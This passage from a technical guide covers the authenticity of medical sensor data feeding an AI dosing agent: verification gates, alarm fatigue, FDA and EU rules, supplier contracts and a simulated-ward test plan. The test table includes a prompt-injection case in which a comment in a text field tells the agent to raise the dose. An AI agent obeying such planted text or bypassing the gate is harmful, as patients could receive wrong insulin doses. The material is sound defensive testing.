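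Relaxing the checks after many failures would create the opposite weakness, because an attacker could cause failures until the gate accepted unverified readings. Denning and colleagues recognised this problem in their own design, where an attacker who jammed the worn device's signals could make the implant behave as though the patient had removed the device, and so give anyone access. They suggested sending the signals at unpredictable times and warning the patient about jamming, but left the details to further work.

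Repeated requests for new readings can also cause harm by draining a sensor's battery. James and colleagues describe this risk for implants, whose batteries may have to last 5 to 15 years. A continuous glucose monitor should answer challenges only from an authenticated gate and limit how many it answers each hour.

The pattern of failures can help staff find the cause. If one sensor fails, staff should first examine that sensor and its connection. If 40 monitors fail in the same minute, the cause is probably something they share, such as an expired issuing certificate, a wrong clock on the gateway, or malware there. The gate should then send one urgent warning about the shared system and list the affected patients by how soon each patient's drug becomes dangerous.

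### Warnings that staff learn to dismiss

In the hypothetical hospital above, 99% of failed checks are not caused by attacks. If each produced the same "authentication failed" message at the bedside, nurses would soon start dismissing it, including the few times it mattered. Preuveneers considers a detector that nobody trusts worse than no detector, and notes that hospital staff work around controls that get in their way. Felippe and colleagues list alarm fatigue among the reasons a dangerous change in blood pressure can go uncorrected.

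Most alerts about failed checks should never reach a nurse. The gate can warn the equipment department weeks before a certificate expires, and it can try a second reading before reporting a damaged message. When a nurse must act, the alert should state what the treatment is doing and what the nurse needs to do: "Blood pressure unconfirmed. Norepinephrine continuing at the current rate. Check the cuff within 5 minutes." FDA also recommends showing why the device changed modes, how much drug it has delivered and the patient's recent vital signs.

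The hospital can find out whether staff still pay attention to failed checks by recording how quickly they respond, how often they override a check, and why. If nurses override the same check 50 times in a week and every reading proves correct, the hospital should repair the check or change the response to it before someone overrides it for a false reading. Retraining the nurses is unlikely to help, because they were right to accept those readings.

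## Testing a deployment and meeting regulators' requirements

A hospital that has installed signatures, a verification gate and a fallback for each drug still needs evidence that they work together. Regulators require some evidence from manufacturers, but they mostly review products one at a time, so the hospital has to test its own combination of sensor, gateway and agent.

### What US law requires and what FDA recommends

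The binding US rules are in Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (*Ensuring cybersecurity of devices*). They apply to any "cyber device", which contains software, can connect to the internet and has features that could be vulnerable to attack. FDA considers a device able to connect if it has Bluetooth or a USB port, even if the manufacturer didn't intend it to connect. A CGM, a bedside monitor and a dosing app would therefore normally qualify.

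The duties in Section 524B took effect on 29 March 2023 and apply to the company that asks FDA to authorise the device. Older equipment, such as McKee's 2004 central station, is exempt unless its manufacturer makes a new submission. The company must give FDA a plan for finding and handling vulnerabilities and a list of the device's software components. It must also maintain processes that provide "reasonable assurance" of cybersecurity, and release patches. The section does not mention signed readings.

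FDA gives more detailed advice in *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), which it reissued on 3 February. According to DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026), FDA classed the changes as minor. The guidance is not binding, and FDA uses "should" in it to mean that something is recommended.

FDA writes that "integrity alone does not provide assurance that the data is real". It recommends that devices prove the authenticity of the information they generate, and cites the link between a CGM and an automated insulin pump as a case where false data could harm a patient. FDA's advice for data that a device receives is to "verify the integrity of all incoming data", but it also warns: "Cryptographic authentication schemes verify data integrity, but do not verify data validity."

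| Subject | Binding under Section 524B | Recommended by FDA |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | A plan for handling them; patches on a justified regular cycle, and as soon as possible for critical flaws | A timeline for patches; regular security testing after release |
| Software components | A list for FDA | A machine-readable list that users can also obtain |
| Authenticity of readings | Only the general duty of reasonable assurance | Cryptographic authentication of messages and other communications |
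| Replay | Same general duty | Anti-replay measures, such as random numbers used once, in critical communications |
| Plausibility | Same general duty | Checks that incoming values are within safe limits, where appropriate |

FDA also recommends that manufacturers treat hospital networks as hostile and assume that an attacker can alter, drop and replay messages. It advises against relying on cyclic redundancy checks, which are short codes for detecting accidental errors. An attacker who changes a reading can compute a new code to match.

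Manufacturers that ignore these recommendations risk being refused clearance. FDA gives the hypothetical example of a central station alarm that lacks the encryption needed to counter a newly identified threat. FDA would probably refuse to clear the device if the manufacturer's additional data were inadequate. The manufacturer may use a method other than the recommended one, but it has to show that the method works.

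FDA's advice on AI is less settled. Its guidance on AI-enabled devices has been in draft since January 2025. FDA plans to finish it in the 2027 fiscal year and to draft separate advice on generative AI, as Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*.

### European device rules and the AI Act

Two European Union laws apply to AI agents that recommend doses. One of them, the Medical Device Regulation, already requires manufacturers to develop software according to the state of the art, including in information security, and to specify the IT security measures the software needs to run as intended.

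The AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems. Medical software that uses AI is high-risk if an outside body has to assess it before sale, as is normally the case for software that recommends doses. According to DLA Piper, the duties include data governance, robustness, human oversight, cybersecurity and monitoring after sale.

Those duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices. A product on sale before then must comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

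Once the AI Act's duties apply, a high-risk system must resist outsiders who try to change its outputs by exploiting its vulnerabilities. The Act mentions inputs designed to make a model err, which could include a forged glucose reading, but it lets the manufacturer choose the defence. A hospital that controls an agent's input data will have to ensure that the data is relevant and representative enough for the agent's purpose.

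The rules may change again before 2028. The European Commission had proposed exempting medical devices from most of the AI Act, but the law firm Gleiss Lutz reports that the Council and Parliament decided against this in May 2026. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where it will limit AI Act requirements because device law already provides equal protection. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, a pending revision of the device rules would make them the main framework for medical AI. MedTech Europe, the industry's trade body, hopes that revision will resolve its concerns about parallel requirements.

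A manufacturer planning a dosing agent should also check which kinds of AI its assessment body is allowed to assess. The European Union has created codes for these kinds, and agentic AI comes under the code for emerging technologies that no other code covers.

### Security standards for health software

Following standards is a recognised way for manufacturers to meet parts of these requirements. The most relevant standard is IEC 81001-5-1, which covers security activities throughout the life of health software. FDA names it as one possible framework for secure development and says it may partly satisfy the agency's testing recommendations.

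| Standard | What it covers | What a hospital still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 81001-5-1 | Security activities in the software's life cycle | Which fields of a reading the product protects, and how far |
| ANSI/AAMI SW96 | Management of security risks by device manufacturers | Whether the chosen protections work |
| ANSI/UL 2900 | Cybersecurity of products that connect to a network | How the product behaves with another supplier's gateway |
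| IEC TR 80001-2-2 | Communication of a device's security needs, risks and controls | Whether the hospital's network meets those needs |

A manufacturer could follow IEC 81001-5-1 carefully and still decide that TLS to the gateway is enough. A certificate of conformity is therefore good evidence of an orderly development process, but it gives little assurance that a reading is authentic after passing through three companies' products.

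The European standards are still being developed. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the Commission must now request unified standards that cover both the AI Act and existing product law. Until those exist, a manufacturer may have to work with two separate sets.

### Who is responsible when the suppliers differ

Suppose one company makes a glucose sensor, another the gateway and a third the agent. Even if each company has met the rules for its own product, malware on the gateway could change a reading from 90 to 270 mg/dL and lead the agent to recommend 4 units of insulin.

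FDA says that manufacturers, hospitals, clinicians and patients share responsibility for medical device cybersecurity. It also holds manufacturers responsible for identifying risks in the systems where they expect their devices to operate. If an agent's manufacturer expects readings to pass through a hospital gateway, it therefore has to consider what a compromised gateway could do. The manufacturer may transfer some of the risk to the hospital, but FDA recommends that it first assess the risk and explain it to the people who will manage it.

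Chase and colleagues point out that medical device regulation does not cover cloud providers, and suggest setting their security duties by contract. A manufacturer can also require contingency plans through the supplier controls in ISO 13485, a quality standard that FDA made part of its binding rules in February 2026.

From August 2028, the European Union will require a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk medical AI system and any company whose tools, models or components it uses. The agreement must specify the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. Companies that break this rule can be fined. The rule clearly covers a company that sells a language model to the agent's manufacturer, but it is less clear whether it covers a sensor that the hospital bought separately.

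A hospital should therefore put the division of work in its own contracts. One reasonable division would be:

| Party | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Sensor manufacturer | Sign readings, protect the keys and explain how to verify the signatures |
| Gateway supplier | Preserve the signed originals and record every conversion |
| Agent supplier | Use only readings that have passed the gate, and log those behind each dose |
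| Hospital | Link devices to patients, revoke lost devices, choose fallbacks and test the combination |

The contracts should also name one party to lead the investigation of a wrong dose and require the others to supply their logs. Otherwise, each supplier could show that its own product worked as specified while nobody found the source of the false value. A hospital that substantially modifies an agent may become the provider under the AI Act and take on the provider's duties.

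### No rule requires signatures from sensor to agent

Section 524B, FDA's guidance, the Medical Device Regulation and the AI Act do not require a signature that stays with a reading from the sensor to the agent. FDA comes closest by asking manufacturers to describe how they protect data at every handoff between systems and to list where each signature or other proof of authenticity is checked.

But a manufacturer can satisfy those recommendations by securing each connection separately. FDA's definition of authenticity covers the path from the source to "the point at which authenticity is verified". If that point is the gateway, the definition does not cover what happens to the reading afterwards. A hospital that wants readings protected until they reach the agent has to ask for this in the purchase contract.

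### A test plan for a simulated ward

The hospital can test the combination without involving patients. It needs a simulated patient whose true glucose the evaluator knows, sensors with test keys, the gateway software it plans to use, a copy of the record with invented patients, the verification gate and the agent. Any pump should deliver into a container. The evaluator can include a real sensor by using a flow cell like the one in Bird and colleagues' experiment.

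Before starting, the evaluator should define four measures:

- unsafe doses issued, meaning doses that differ by more than a set margin from what the clinician's formula gives for the true glucose, including insulin wrongly withheld
- detection time, from the start of the fault to the first refusal or warning
- true readings refused, as a share of all accurate and current readings from correctly linked devices
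- added delay, which is the extra time between measurement and decision when the gate is on

The evaluator should record all four in every test. The last column below gives the most informative one.

| Test | What the evaluator does | Expected result | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered value | Changes a reading after the sensor signs it | The signature or comparison with the signed original fails | Unsafe doses |
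| Changed unit | Relabels 15.0 mmol/L as 15.0 mg/dL; separately, converts a reading correctly | The gate refuses the relabelled reading and accepts the conversion | Unsafe doses; true readings refused |
| Replay | Resends a reading from three minutes ago, then one from last week | The gate refuses both | Unsafe doses |
| Delay | Holds accurate readings for 45 minutes | They enter the history but do not support a dose | Time until the gate reports missing readings |
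| Swapped patient | Moves a sensor to another simulated patient without updating the link | The gate suspends the link and blocks doses for both patients | Detection time |
| Revoked key | Revokes a certificate while the sensor keeps sending | The gate refuses readings from its next revocation check | Time from revocation to refusal |
| Compromised gateway | Makes the gateway change values, remove signatures and drop readings | The gate refuses the changed and unsigned readings and reports the gaps | Unsafe doses; detection time |
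| Slow drift | Adds 1 mg/dL a minute for an hour before signing | Signatures pass; an independent measurement reveals the error | Largest error before detection |
| False physical signal | Gives the sensor a glucose solution that does not match the simulated patient | Signatures pass; a second sensor or a finger-prick disagrees | Detection time |
| Instructions in a text field | Adds a comment telling the agent to raise the dose | The dose is the same as in a run without the comment | Unsafe doses |

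The false values should look plausible. If the evaluator changes 90 mg/dL to 270, the plausibility check may stop the dose even though the signature check is broken. A better test starts from a steady 110 mg/dL and changes the next reading to 130. That rise is only 4 mg/dL a minute, so only the signature check is likely to catch it, but it would produce an unnecessary half unit of insulin. The log should show which check refused each reading.

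A cautious agent can also make a faulty gate look good. The evaluator should repeat the tests, replacing the agent with a simple program that always proposes 4 units. If an unsafe dose gets through, the gate is at fault. Tests with the real agent are still necessary, especially for hidden instructions.

The evaluator should run the system for several simulated days without attacks to measure how many true readings it refuses, because a system that refused every reading would also stop every forged one. Those days should include meals, exercise, radio gaps and sensor changes. The evaluator should also measure the delay the system adds, for which the slowest 1% of readings matter more than the average. The FDA recommends checking security controls under maximum traffic, so the delay test should include a run with every simulated bed sending data at once.

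These tests cover known faults. FDA also recommends sending malformed and unexpected data and hiring penetration testers, who look for new ways to break in. Some of this testing should happen regularly, for example every year. A hospital should also repeat its own tests whenever a supplier updates the sensor, gateway, gate or agent.

### How much zero failures proves

Suppose the evaluator makes 300 independent attempts to get an altered reading through, and all fail. The success rate could still be above zero. If each attempt has a probability *p* of succeeding, the chance of seeing no successes in *n* attempts is

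(1 − p)ⁿ

With *p* = 1% and *n* = 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A system that lets through one altered reading in 100 would pass the test about one time in twenty. Setting the expression equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound, which is close to 3/*n* for large *n* (the "rule of three").

An attacker may be able to try many times, so even a low success rate can be dangerous. The last column shows the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts if the true rate equals the upper bound.

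| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound | Chance of a success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | Almost certain |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1% |

The same bound applies to accurate readings that the gate refuses. If the gate accepts all 300 accurate readings in a test, it may still refuse up to 1% of accurate readings in use. At that rate, a ward with 600 daily dose decisions would have six unnecessary refusals a day.

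The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the attacks that matter. Sending the same altered reading to a deterministic gate 300 times counts as one trial, because the result is always the same. The evaluator should vary the patient, glucose level, device, time and size of the change. Spreading 300 trials equally over the ten tests leaves 30 for each, so the upper bound for any single type of attack is 10%.

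An evaluator should not remove a failure from the count after a repair. One failure in 300 raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 1.6%. If the supplier then changes the software, the evaluator should restart the count from zero for the new version.

The bound also doesn't estimate how likely a real attack is to succeed. FDA considers it impossible to calculate the likelihood of cyber incidents from historical data, and recommends assessing how easily someone could exploit a weakness instead. An attacker will look for a method the evaluator left out. If a penetration tester finds one reliable way around the gate, that outweighs thousands of trials in which other attacks failed.

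### Questions for a supplier

A hospital should ask for documents and test results that it can check. Manufacturers prepare much of this material for FDA, although FDA does not recommend giving all of it to customers. Many also complete a standard form, the Manufacturer Disclosure Statement for Medical Device Security. The form is a useful start, but its answers are the manufacturer's own.

| Question | Evidence that answers it | Weak answer |
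|---|---|---|
| Where does protection of a reading begin, and where does the last check take place? | A data-flow diagram showing every handoff, with the signed fields listed | "All data is encrypted" |
| Does every device have its own key? | The key-generation procedure, and different public keys from a sample of devices | A statement that the product uses certificates |
| What happens if someone controls the gateway? | Logs from tests in which the gateway altered, dropped and stripped readings | A firewall diagram |
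| How soon does the system refuse a revoked device? | A timed demonstration on the hospital's test network | A policy on revocation |
| Can the agent obtain data or issue a dose without passing the gate? | A list of its permissions and connections, and failed attempts to bypass the gate | A prompt that tells the agent to verify its data |
| How often did unsafe doses get through, and how often did the gate refuse true readings? | The number of trials and failures for each type of attack, with the software version | "No failures in testing" |
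| Who looked for weaknesses? | The original penetration test report, including the testers' independence, scope, methods and findings | A one-page summary |
| What happens to treatment when readings fail? | A demonstration of the fallback for each drug, including what staff see | "The system fails safe" |
| How long will the supplier fix vulnerabilities, and how quickly? | An end-of-support date, a component list and past times from discovery to installed patch | A promise of regular updates |
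| Who investigates a wrong dose? | A signed contract that names the lead and gives access to every supplier's logs | "Security is a shared responsibility" |
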